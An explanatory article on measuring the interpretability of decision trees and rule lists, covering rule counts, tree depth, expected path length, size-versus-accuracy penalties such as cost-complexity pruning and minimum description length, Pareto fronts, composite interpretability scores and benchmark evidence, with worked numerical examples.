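# Rule counts, rule length and tree depth as measures of interpretability, and the search for measures that fit other models

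## What a function-level measure is, and how rules and trees are counted

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a model reaches its predictions. A model is a procedure that a computer has learned from data. It takes an input, such as a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. Some models fit on a page as a few if-then statements or a small flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Others, especially neural networks, consist of so many numbers that a person learns almost nothing by reading them.

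To show that one interpretable model is more readable than another, researchers usually report the number of rules, the length of the rules or the depth of the tree, and treat smaller figures as better. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, observed that the literature gives very little space to model complexity and that researchers generally estimate it from size, which the survey calls a rough approximation.

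Counting rules is easy to do and repeat, and it needs no volunteers. But Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and a rule count doesn't test whether any human understands the model. The count is a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for that understanding. It is useful only if a better score means that a person can do more with the model.

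### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and what they do. At the most demanding level, which they call application-grounded, real users work on the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether they spot more errors or discriminate less. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

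Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay volunteers can replace the specialists, which gives a larger pool of subjects at lower cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three possible experiments:

- forced choice, where a volunteer sees two explanations and picks the better one;
- forward simulation, where the volunteer sees an explanation and an input and must work out the model's output, whether or not that output is correct;
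- counterfactual simulation, where the volunteer also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher chooses a formal definition of interpretability, uses it to compute a score for each model, and compares the scores. Rule count and tree depth are measures of this kind.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once someone has validated the model class (a family of models with the same form, such as decision trees) or the penalty on complexity, for instance through human-grounded experiments. They add that it may also suit a method that is not yet mature, or a case where experiments on people would be unethical. Validation matters most, because immaturity and ethics can excuse a researcher from testing on people but don't make the proxy right. Doshi-Velez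 and Kim give two examples of good practice: showing that a model of an accepted class now predicts better, and showing that a new method produces sparser models than its rivals. In both cases they note in brackets that they assume someone has run the human experiments.

Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, in its section *Evaluation of Interpretability*, calls this function level evaluation. In its example, earlier studies have established that end users understand decision trees, so tree depth can serve as the proxy, and shorter trees get better scores. Molnar adds that it would make sense to require that the tree still predicts well and doesn't lose too much predictive performance compared with a larger one. Without this requirement, a tree with no tests, which gives every patient the same diagnosis, would get the best score because its depth is zero. The example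 sets no limit on the acceptable loss, and researchers have written several formulas for weighing that loss against simplicity.

In practice, researchers tend to treat a citation as enough to meet the requirement of prior validation. In *Regularized impurity reduction*, Zhang and Gionis (2022) try to learn small and accurate trees. They concede that interpretability is ill-defined, adopt tree complexity as "a commonly-accepted proxy", and cite Doshi-Velez and Kim, among others, in support. This is a generous reading of Doshi-Velez and Kim, who mention that people have considered decision trees interpretable in many situations but list the choice of proxies among the field's open problems.

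### Rules, rule sets, rule lists and trees

A rule is an if-then statement. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, write it as a condition that joins several tests with "and", followed by a prediction. An example is "if the patient is over 65 and has a cough, then predict pneumonia". A rule applies only to inputs that pass every test.

One rule rarely covers all inputs, so a model usually contains several, arranged as a rule set or a rule list. A reader can take each rule in a rule set independently of the others, in any order. In a rule list, the reader starts at the top, and the first rule whose condition holds gives the prediction. Both forms may have a default for inputs that no rule covers.

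Two rules in a set can apply to the same patient and predict different things. *No silver bullet*, an article on explaining interpretable models, points out that such a set does not define a classification function, since one input then has two answers. Designers therefore add a way of settling the conflict, such as a majority vote, which the reader must also know about. A list avoids the conflict by applying its rules in order. The fourth rule applies only if the first three do not, so nobody can read it correctly in isolation, and Guidotti and colleagues noted in their 2018 survey that ordered lists may be harder to interpret for this reason.

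A decision tree arranges its tests as a branching diagram. Each internal node holds one test, each branch leaving the node stands for one outcome, and each leaf holds a prediction. An input enters at the root and follows the branches until it arrives at a leaf. The route from the root to any leaf is itself a rule: join the outcomes along the way with "and", and put the leaf's prediction after "then". A tree that first tests whether a patient is over 65 and then, for the older patients only, tests for a cough has three leaves and so yields three rules:

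- if the patient is 65 or younger, predict no pneumonia;
- if the patient is over 65 and has no cough, predict no pneumonia;
- if the patient is over 65 and has a cough, predict pneumonia.

Every patient satisfies exactly one of these rules, so the rules cannot conflict as they can in other rule sets. Any tree can be converted into a set of rules this way, but Margot and Luta note that not every set of rules has an equivalent tree.

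### The counts

Because trees and rules translate into one another, most of the counts apply to both.

- **Number of rules.** For a tree this equals the number of leaves, as Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, set out, because each leaf ends one path.
- **Rule length.** The number of tests in a rule's condition. For a whole model, researchers report the average or the maximum.
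- **Total tests.** The sum of the lengths of all the rules. Margot and Luta call this the interpretability index.
- **Tree depth.** The number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf, which is also the length of the longest rule that the tree yields.
- **Number of nodes.** Internal nodes and leaves together. When every test has two outcomes, the tree has one more leaf than it has internal nodes.
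- **Expected path length.** The number of tests that an input meets on its way through the tree, averaged over the data.

Only expected path length needs data as well as the model. Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) call it average depth in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* and define it as the sum over all leaves v of p(v) × depth(v), where p(v) is the probability that a random input reaches leaf v and depth(v) is the number of tests on the way there. *Exploring the Decision Forest*, a study from 1994, had already plotted the error of trees against this measure. It also noted that ID3, an early tree-learning algorithm, chooses its tests to try to minimise the number needed to classify an example.

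Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Many use "rule size" to mean rule length, but *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* uses it to mean the number of instances a rule covers. This is nearly the opposite, because adding a test to a rule makes it longer but cannot increase its coverage. Researchers also differ over what to count along a path. A rule that tests whether age is above 30 and then whether age is below 50 contains two tests but only one attribute. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) counts the decision steps the tree executes and contrasts this with earlier work by Souza and colleagues, who count distinct attributes. It also warns that a complete path may not be a minimal explanation, because some of its conditions may be redundant.

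Zhang and Gionis assign a cost to each test in a decision tree, since some medical tests are far more expensive than others, and minimise the expected cost of classifying an input. If all tests cost the same, this is equivalent to minimising expected path length.

### Two trees compared

The counts would be interchangeable if they always ranked models in the same order. A small example shows that they do not.

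Tree A is balanced. Every input goes through three tests, each with two outcomes, so the tree has 8 leaves, all at depth 3. Tree B is a chain of five tests. In each of the first four, one outcome leads to a prediction and the other to the next test. Both outcomes of the fifth test lead to predictions, so the tree has 6 leaves, at depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Suppose that each test in Tree B splits the data that reaches it in half.

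| Count | Tree A (balanced) | Tree B (chain) | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 3 | 5 | A |
| Average rule length | 3 | 3.33 | A |
| Number of rules (leaves) | 8 | 6 | B |
| Number of nodes | 15 | 11 | B |
| Total tests over all rules | 24 | 20 | B |
| Expected path length | 3 | 1.94 | B |

A has 8 rules of 3 tests each, for a total of 24 tests. B has 6 rules, and their total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 tests, an average of 3.33 per rule. In B, half of the data meets one test, a quarter meets two, an eighth three, a sixteenth four and the last sixteenth five. The expected path length of B is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.3125 = 1.9375.

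Depth and average rule length favour A, while the other four counts favour B. The disagreement can grow without limit. Moakhar and colleagues show that, under the same halving assumption, the expected path length of a chain never exceeds 2, however long the chain is, while its depth increases with every test added. A researcher who ranks trees by depth would rate a chain of 50 tests as very hard to interpret, although the average input leaves it after about two.

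B's advantage on expected path length depends on the data, however. If only a quarter of the remaining inputs left the chain at each step, B's expected path length would be 3.05, slightly worse than A's. A hospital that used B on a new group of patients could therefore get a different interpretability score for the same tree. A's score would stay the same because all its paths have the same length.

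The counts also depend on how the model is written down. B turns naturally into a rule list: if the first test succeeds, predict this; otherwise, if the second succeeds, predict that; and so on down to a default. This form makes identical predictions with five rules of one test each, plus the default, for a total of 5 tests where the unfolded rules had 20. The other 15 tests are implicit in "otherwise", and a reader must still bear them in mind to understand the last rule. This is one reason to distrust total tests as a measure for lists. In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues suggest that a fairer measure would be the average number of conditions evaluated to classify a set of records, which for B is 1.94 in either form. They add that this measures the explanation more than the list itself.

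That remark rests on the distinction between global and local interpretability. Someone who audits a model for bias has to understand all of it, so the number of nodes or rules seems the relevant measure. Someone who must justify a single refusal of credit needs to understand only the path that led to it. Zhang and Gionis treat the number of nodes as closer to the global notion and tree height as a local one, and they prefer expected path length because it combines elements of both. They argue that height is too strict, since it may be impossible to classify every input with few tests. That is reasonable for the average case, but a short average doesn't help the person who receives the longest explanation. In tree B, one input in sixteen goes through all five tests.

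None of the counts comes with a natural threshold. Margot and Luta avoid needing one by dividing the smallest total in the comparison by each model's own total, so B would score 1 and A would score 20/24, or 0.83. They acknowledge that scoring a model alone would require a threshold, and suggest a survey to find the largest rule set that people are willing to use. Others set a threshold themselves. *Chaos-Embedded Multi-Objective Intelligent Optimization-Based Explainable Classification Model*, which predicts infestations of cherry fruit fly, considers rules interpretable when their average length is below 5 conditions, and reports an average of 3.45. Trees A and B would both meet this threshold, so it doesn't help choose between them.

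### Simulatability and cognitive chunks

If the counts disagree, choosing between them requires a separate criterion. The most common candidate is simulatability, which is how well a reader can work out the model's output for a given input from the model or its explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a model as fully understood if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He notes that a decision tree's total size may grow much faster than the length of a path from root to leaf, and suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the computation behind a single prediction. The same conflict between global and local counts thus arises within simulatability.

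Lipton also denied that any model class is interpretable by nature. He argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. If he is right, validating decision trees as a class, as in Molnar's example, is not enough, and researchers would also have to establish how large a tree can get before people can no longer follow it.

Researchers can test simulatability directly through forward simulation, but there is no standard procedure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and mentions an earlier study that measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output. Other researchers do not test people. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable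 models, defines simulatability in terms of what a human can inspect and calculate, but implements it as structural constraints on the models. This may be sensible for a benchmark, but it cannot provide evidence that the constraints make models easier to simulate, because it assumes that they do.

Cognitive chunks, Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for the basic units of an explanation, raise a different problem for counting. They connect the term with the way people group pieces of information. A chunk may be a raw feature, such as a blood pressure reading, or a concept that covers many features, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. What counts as one chunk depends on the reader's expertise. If a rule has five tests, and three of them together describe a well-known syndrome, a layperson has five items to keep in mind and a specialist may have only three, but the rule length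 is 5 for both. Replacing the three tests with the syndrome's name would shorten the rule to 3, which would help the specialist but may well leave the layperson worse off.

Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore ask what form the chunks take, how many there are, and whether they build on one another in a structured way. They propose these as hypotheses to test in experiments with people. Choosing between tree A and tree B requires the same experiments, to find out which of the counts, if any, varies with what a reader can do with the model.

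## How size is penalised against lost accuracy

Researchers who want a small model that still predicts well have to decide how much accuracy to give up for each leaf or rule they remove.

Researchers have four main ways of deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller model. They can add a penalty for size to the model's error, set a limit on the accuracy they are prepared to lose, list every model that offers a defensible trade-off and leave the choice to the user, or combine size and performance in a single score.

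### A price for each leaf

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone (1984) introduced cost-complexity pruning in *Classification and Regression Trees*, the book that gave the CART algorithm its name. CART grows a large tree one test at a time and then prunes it by replacing whole branches with single leaves. It looks for the pruned tree with the lowest value of

error + α × number of leaves

Here, error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, and α is the penalty for each leaf. If α is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the error by more than one percentage point.

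Suppose that pruning produces three trees for the same task, with 2, 5 and 12 leaves and errors of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.12. The best tree depends on α:

| Tree | Error | Cost at α = 0.001 | Cost at α = 0.01 | Cost at α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 leaves | 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.22 | **0.26** |
| 5 leaves | 0.14 | 0.145 | **0.19** | 0.29 |
| 12 leaves | 0.12 | **0.132** | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Going from 2 leaves to 5 lowers the error by 0.06, or 0.02 per extra leaf. Going from 5 to 12 lowers it by another 0.02, or about 0.003 per extra leaf. The 5-leaf tree therefore has the lowest penalised error when α, the penalty per leaf, is between about 0.003 and 0.02.

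CART finds these break-even values without trying every α. For each internal node, it calculates how much the error would rise if a single leaf replaced the branch below, and divides this by how many fewer leaves the tree would have. It collapses the branch with the lowest result and repeats the calculation until only the root remains. This produces a series of ever smaller trees, each the best pruned tree for some range of α.

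Breiman and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, training on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. This finds the tree that predicts new cases best, but it doesn't measure how many leaves a person can follow. The same penalty serves both prediction and interpretability, so the two aims are easy to confuse. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), for example, describes a penalty on the size of rule lists as limiting overfitting "while also improving interpretability".

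Up to a point, making a tree easier to read doesn't conflict with accuracy on new data. In a comparison of tree-learning programs on two datasets, *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) found that the larger trees from one program improved training accuracy but not test accuracy, so pruning them would not have reduced accuracy on new data. Beyond that point, a smaller tree makes more mistakes, and a researcher who still wants one for the reader's sake has to raise the size penalty α by an amount that cross-validation can't determine.

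### A limit on lost accuracy

A limit on extra error is easier to explain to a user than a penalty per leaf. The researcher decides how much extra error is tolerable and picks the smallest tree within that limit.

With a limit of 0.03 over the error of the largest tree, trees with an error of up to 0.15 qualify. The 5-leaf and 12-leaf trees both do, and the rule picks the 5-leaf tree, as the penalty did for middling values of α. With a limit of 0.01, the error can be at most 0.13, and only the 12-leaf tree qualifies. The 2-leaf tree qualifies once the limit reaches 0.08.

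Breiman and colleagues also proposed a limit of this kind. Their one-standard-error rule takes the smallest tree whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. The tolerance is based on the uncertainty of the error estimate, so the accuracy the researcher gives up may not be real. Lage and colleagues (2018) use a fixed accuracy threshold to decide which models to show people.

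A weakness of setting the limit relative to the largest tree is that the choice depends on which trees were compared. If someone adds a 40-leaf tree with an error of 0.10, a limit of 0.03 now excludes every tree with an error above 0.13. The choice moves from 5 leaves to 12, although neither tree has changed. An absolute threshold, such as "at least 85% accurate", avoids this.

Researchers can also fix the largest size they will accept and look for the most accurate model within it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, notes that many recent methods optimise accuracy under soft constraints (penalties) or hard constraints (maximums) on the number of leaves. These constraints also make the computation feasible. According to the survey, the best methods for finding optimal trees can handle thousands of samples and tens of yes-or-no variables in about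 ten minutes if the size constraints are suitable.

### Optimal trees and rule lists

CART chooses its tests greedily, taking whichever looks best at each step. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that such methods tend to produce suboptimal trees and give no way of knowing how suboptimal they are. This matters for any claim about how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model interpretable, since a small tree that predicts badly may do so because of the search rather than its size.

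Their algorithm, GOSDT, minimises nearly the same quantity as cost-complexity pruning:

loss + λ × number of leaves

GOSDT searches over all possible trees, while CART considers only pruned versions of the tree it has grown. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, CART learned a tree with 16 leaves for a standard test problem called Monk 2, and GOSDT learned one with 9.

CORELS, introduced in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), does the same for rule lists. It minimises the share of misclassified cases plus λ times the number of rules, not counting the default. One list in the paper predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and defaults to "no"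 for everyone else. With three rules counted, its penalty at λ = 0.01 would be 0.03.

Every part of an optimal model must reduce the error by at least as much as it adds to the penalty. A split that turns one leaf into two, for example, raises a tree's penalty by λ. If the split lowers the error by less than λ, undoing it reduces the total of error and penalty, so the optimal tree cannot contain that split. With 1,000 training cases and λ = 0.01, such a split must correct at least 10 predictions.

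Likewise, a rule that catches fewer than 10 of the 1,000 cases cannot correct the 10 mistakes needed to offset its penalty, so it cannot appear in the optimal list. Angelino and colleagues use a bound of this type to discard rules that capture too little data. This speeds up the search, but a rule for a condition affecting 8 patients in 1,000 will never appear, however accurate and easy to read it is.

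The penalty also removes splits that don't change any prediction. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), which describes a predecessor of GOSDT, points out that its method never produces two leaves with the same label from one split. BinOCT, a rival program, always builds complete trees of a fixed depth and often includes useless splits. Removing such splits clearly helps a reader who only wants the prediction. A reader who also wants to know how certain the prediction is may lose information. If a split separates a leaf where 95% of patients are ill from one where 55% are ill, both leaves predict illness, so the penalty merges them.

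A positive λ also caps the size of the best tree. A tree with a single leaf always predicts the most common outcome. If it is wrong in 40% of cases, its total is 0.40 + λ, and the optimal tree's total can be no higher. Since each leaf adds λ to the total, an optimal tree can have at most 0.40/λ + 1 leaves, which is 41 when λ is 0.01. GOSDT uses bounds like this one to avoid examining every tree. It calculates the lowest total that any completion of a half-built tree could reach. If that is no lower than the total of the best tree found so far, it discards the half-built tree and all its completions.

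The same λ can require an extra leaf to correct very different numbers of mistakes, depending on how the researcher measures loss. GOSDT can minimise several kinds of loss besides plain error, including balanced error, which averages the error rates for positive and negative cases. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients are ill. One missed illness adds 0.001 to the loss under plain error, but half of 1/50, or 0.01, under balanced error. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf therefore has to correct 10 mistakes under plain error but only one missed illness under balanced error.

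Data preparation also affects the trade-off. Some programs save time by ruling out any split between neighbouring cases with the same label. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Anyone comparing small trees made this way with a more complex model would attribute the missing 1.3 points to interpretability rather than to the shortcut.

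These methods guarantee the best total of error and size penalty for a given λ and way of counting size. CORELS penalises a rule with two tests as much as a rule with one, so the length of its rules depends on which candidates the user supplies. GOSDT penalises each leaf and ignores depth. The penalties also do not transfer from one form of model to another. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* argues that rule lists can express more than trees of the same size (measured by tree depth or the length of the longest rule), and concludes that they can be more compact and therefore more interpretable. But neither penalty accounts for the earlier rules that a reader of a list has to keep in mind.

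Angelino and colleagues judged their rule lists by cross-validated accuracy. They call the lists completely interpretable because the rules give a reason for each prediction. That may well be true of a list with three rules, but they did not base λ, the penalty for each rule, on any observation of readers.

### Overlap between rules

Counting the rules in a rule set is not enough, because two rules may apply to the same case. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) therefore optimises a weighted sum of seven terms. Two reward accuracy, one by favouring rules that misclassify few cases and the other by favouring sets in which as many cases as possible are classified correctly by at least one rule. Three penalise the number of rules, their total length and any outcome that no rule predicts. The last two penalise overlap, one between rules that make the same prediction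 and the other between rules that make different predictions.

*A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (2021) lists measures that researchers use for rule-based surrogate models, which are simpler models trained to imitate more complex ones. These include the number of cases that a rule covers, the length of the longest rule, and overlap, which is the number of cases that two rules both cover.

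Penalising overlap makes sense, since the main attraction of a rule set is that a person can read each rule on its own. But reducing overlap usually makes the rules longer. For example, a set might have one rule for patients over 65 with a cough and another for smokers. It has three tests in total, and older smokers with a cough fall under both rules. To remove the overlap without leaving anyone out, the designer could keep the first rule and replace the second with one rule for smokers aged 65 or under and another for smokers over 65 without a cough. The set now has three rules and seven tests. Whether that is an improvement depends entirely on the weights, and each of the seven terms needs its own weight.

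### A price from description length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, uses information theory to set the penalty for a leaf. A sender who has to convey the correct label of every training case to someone who already has the inputs can transmit a model and then a list of the cases that the model gets wrong. The best model makes the whole message shortest. Both parts are measured in bits, so the code determines how size is weighed against error.

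Suppose there are 1,000 cases and 32 possible yes-or-no tests. Naming a test takes 5 bits, since 2 to the power of 5 is 32. Each node needs another bit to show whether it is a test or a leaf, and each leaf needs one more for its prediction. The 12-leaf tree from the earlier example then takes 90 bits and the 5-leaf tree 34. Identifying one mistake among 1,000 cases takes about 10 bits. The full message is about 1,290 bits for the 12-leaf tree, with its 120 mistakes, and about 1,434 for the 5-leaf tree, with its 140, so the larger tree scores clearly better.

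However, the sender can transmit the mistakes in fewer bits. If the sender states how many mistakes there are and then identifies which set of that size occurred, 120 mistakes take about 525 bits and 140 take about 579. The 5-leaf tree now gives the shorter message, by about one bit.

The principle thus replaces an arbitrary λ with a choice of code. This is an improvement because the code can be inspected and the researcher can fix it before seeing any results. But people don't read a tree by decoding it, so the number of bits in a message doesn't measure human effort any more than the number of leaves does.

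### Leaving the choice open: Pareto fronts

All these methods require the trade-off between size and accuracy to be set before the user has seen the options. A Pareto front lets the user choose afterwards. It contains every model that cannot be made smaller without losing accuracy, or more accurate without growing. The trees with 2, 5 and 12 leaves are all on the front. A 9-leaf tree with an error of 0.15 would not be, because the 5-leaf tree is smaller and more accurate.

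A front can also include models that no penalty would select. An 8-leaf tree with an error of 0.135 would be an example. It would belong on the front because no smaller tree is as accurate. But it would beat the 5-leaf tree only if α were below about 0.0017, and the 12-leaf tree only if α were above 0.00375, so no value of α would select it. A limit of 0.015 on the extra error would select this tree, as would a user who can manage 8 leaves but not 12.

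Researchers working on fuzzy rule systems adopted this approach early. A fuzzy rule uses words such as "high" or "old" instead of sharp cut-offs, and a case can satisfy a condition to some degree between 0 and 1. Ishibuchi, Nakashima and Murata (2001), in *Three-objective genetics-based machine learning for linguistic rule extraction*, searched for rule sets with three aims at once: to classify as many training cases correctly as possible, to use few rules and to use few conditions in total.

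The search imitates evolution. It starts with a population of rule sets and gives priority to those that no other set beats on all three aims. It then combines and alters these to make new sets, and repeats the process over many generations. The user receives a collection of rule sets, from very simple ones to more accurate and more complicated ones.

The front grows as researchers add aims. Two equally accurate rule sets, one with 4 rules and 12 conditions and the other with 6 rules and 8 conditions, would both be on it. The balanced tree and the chain compared in the previous section would also both be on it if they were equally accurate and the aims included both depth and number of leaves. These differences might matter to a reader, but the front can't show which ones do.

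### Composite scores

A composite score combines all the measures into one number, usually called something like an "interpretability score". Margot and Luta build theirs from three parts, each between 0 and 1.

Predictivity is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the error of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the most common outcome. If the baseline is wrong in 40% of cases and the model in 14%, predictivity is 1 − 0.14/0.40, or 0.65.

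Stability is a measure of whether the algorithm finds the same rules again when it learns from different data. Margot and Luta train it on two separate samples and calculate

2 × number of shared rules / (rules in the first set + rules in the second set)

If the two sets have 10 and 8 rules and share 6, stability is 12/18, or 0.67. Two samples almost never produce the same cut-off for a continuous quantity such as age, so Margot and Luta first sort the cut-offs into a fixed number of bins. Simplicity, as described in the previous section, is the smallest total number of tests among the models compared, divided by the model's own total.

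The score is a weighted sum of the three parts, and Margot and Luta gave each a weight of one third in their experiments. They compared five algorithms on six regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity such as a house price, and the SIRUS algorithm got the highest score on all six. They argue that a model with high values on all three parts is interpretable in the sense that Doshi-Velez and Kim intended, but their experiments involved no human readers. Their count also treats 100 rules of one test each as exactly as simple as a single rule of 100 tests, which they concede is debatable.

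Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, extend this score to compare a new rule-learning algorithm with its rivals. Their version, E-IPS, has four parts with equal weights:

E-IPS = ¼ × (predictivity + stability + (1 − scaled number of rules) + (1 − scaled number of conditions per rule))

Separating the number of rules from their length addresses the concession about the 100 rules. Murali Krishnan and Hougen also define a Rule Understandability Score (RUS), the average of the same parts except predictivity. They plot RUS against predictive performance to obtain a Pareto front.

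*Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposes four measures and only suggests that someone might combine them. D is the performance lost by using the best transparent model instead of a black box, a model whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. If the black box is 99.5% accurate and the transparent model is 95.5% accurate, D is 0.04. The black box is then justified only if the user is unwilling to give up those four percentage points. R penalises the number of rules in an explanation, F penalises the number of input features it uses, and S penalises instability when the data change slightly.

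The penalty for rules is λ × (number of rules − c), or zero if the model has c rules or fewer. With λ = 0.005, the penalty for five rules is 0.02 if c is 1, the default, and zero if c is 5.

This allowance improves on a flat penalty, which counts the third rule as heavily as the thirtieth. That makes little sense if a person can take in five rules as easily as two. The allowance can also change which tree is chosen. In the earlier example, ordinary pruning chose the 2-leaf tree at a high penalty of 0.03 per leaf. With the first five leaves exempt, the 5-leaf tree is chosen at any penalty above about 0.003, because the 2-leaf tree no longer gains anything by being smaller. Rosenfeld suggests that c might be around 7, based on a well-known estimate of how many items people can hold in mind, but adds that this needs further study for each task.

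Rosenfeld is sceptical of experiments with people because he thinks they are prone to confirmation bias, and he claims that his four measures can't be affected by it. That claim is too strong, because a researcher who picks λ and c after seeing the results can favour a preferred method just as easily as one who designs a user study to suit it. Rosenfeld himself recommends user studies to help set λ.

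### Two objections to composite scores

If an interpretability score includes accuracy, a larger model can score higher simply because it predicts better. For example, in Margot and Luta's results for Boston house prices, the regression tree scores higher than the model from the Covering Algorithm, a method designed to produce very simple rule sets, even though the tree has roughly four times as many tests.

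| Boston housing data | Regression tree | Covering Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Stability | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Simplicity | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Score with all three parts | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Average of stability and simplicity only | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The tree scores as more interpretable than the Covering Algorithm, but the order reverses when predictivity is left out of the score. The Covering Algorithm predicts poorly on these data, which is a good reason to use the tree but does not make the tree easier to understand.

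RUS leaves out accuracy, but it can still score a much larger model above a smaller one. On six public classification datasets, Murali Krishnan and Hougen's random forests (collections of trees that vote on the answer) average about 86 rules and the single decision trees average 17, yet the forests have a mean RUS of 0.48 and the trees 0.32. The forests' rules are shorter, with about two conditions against four, and their rule sets are slightly more stable. Together, these advantages outweigh having five times as many rules. RUS also doesn't count the work of combining the trees' votes, which a reader of a single tree doesn't have to do.

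The other objection is that Margot and Luta scale simplicity to the simplest model in the comparison, so adding a competitor can reverse the order of two models that were already there. This happens in their results for predicting the performance of computer hardware. Without the Covering Algorithm, SIRUS is the simplest model, and the regression tree scores about 0.66 against 0.60 for Node Harvest. Adding the Covering Algorithm, which is much simpler than any of the others, cuts the tree's simplicity from about 0.56 to 0.14 and Node Harvest's from about 0.16 to 0.04. The tree then scores 0.52 and Node Harvest 0.56, although neither model has become easier or harder to understand.

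Margot and Luta acknowledge that their score is meaningful only within the set of algorithms compared. This dependence also appears in SR4-Fit, where the new algorithm's RUS is about 0.70 to 0.74 for classification and 0.93 to 0.94 for regression. Murali Krishnan and Hougen attribute the higher regression figures to the random forest, which did worse on all three parts of the score and so raised its competitors' scores.

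Scaling can also hide differences in size entirely. On the hardware data, a random forest with an average of 4,166 rules has the best E-IPS, at 0.56, ahead of a decision tree with fewer than three rules, at 0.42. Accuracy alone can't explain this, because the forest has the most and the longest rules of the four models compared, and its stability is close to zero. If the scaling ran across the four models, the forest's E-IPS could not exceed about 0.25.

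Over eight regression datasets, the forests have a mean RUS of 0.08 and a mean predictivity of 0.64. Together these imply an E-IPS of about 0.22, but the published values average 0.49, so the two scores must use different scaling. Murali Krishnan and Hougen may have scaled E-IPS over each model's own 30 trials. In that case, a forest with thousands of rules and a tree with three could receive the same score for size.

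### The case for a single score

Despite these problems, a single number is useful. An algorithm that searches through millions of trees needs a way to rank any two of them, and no person can make that judgement each time. GOSDT and CORELS both depend on a single quantity to minimise. Murali Krishnan and Hougen introduce E-IPS because they want one score per model to compare models.

A single score can also prevent selective reporting. With half a dozen counts to choose from, researchers can easily report whichever one favours a new method. They can no longer do this if they publish a formula and its weights in advance, and others can recalculate the score with different weights. Margot and Luta recalculated their own score with weights based on how much each part varies, and report very similar results.

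These arguments support using a single score to choose a model, but not calling that score interpretability. Cost-complexity pruning also adds error to size, but its users don't claim that the total measures how well people understand the tree. Reporting the parts next to the total would remove most of the confusion. Margot and Luta's paper reports all three parts, so readers can see that the Boston tree wins on accuracy and stability but loses on simplicity.

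## What benchmarks show about the accuracy cost of small models

Researchers who propose a method for learning small models usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of datasets. They report each model's accuracy and size, so readers can see how much accuracy they would lose by using a smaller model.

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) publishes VXAI, a catalogue of metrics for explanations. Its entry on size lists 51 works from 1995 to 2024. Thirty measure the depth, nodes or leaves of a tree, or the number or length of rules. Others count relevant features or examples, and a few measure file size in bytes, which works for any format. According to the entry, smaller explanations are generally easier to understand, but it cites no experiment to support this.

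Tests with people are much less common than counts. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. One in five tested the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing.

Benchmarks can show that a tree with 6 leaves is two points less accurate than a tree with 10, but not whether anyone reads the smaller tree faster or with fewer mistakes.

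### Optimal and greedy trees

How much accuracy a small model loses depends partly on how well the learning program searches. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, summarise two earlier comparisons of greedy and optimal trees, by Demirović and colleagues (2022) and van der Linden and colleagues (2024). The optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate on average, though the gap was as large as 10 points on some datasets in the 2022 study.

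The gap in accuracy can be large when tests are only useful in combination. Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of two valves is open. Knowing the state of one valve doesn't help predict a failure, so a greedy program may test something irrelevant first. A tree that tests both valves needs only four leaves and is always right. Babbar and colleagues prove that for some data their method is almost perfectly accurate while a greedy program is hardly more accurate than a coin toss.

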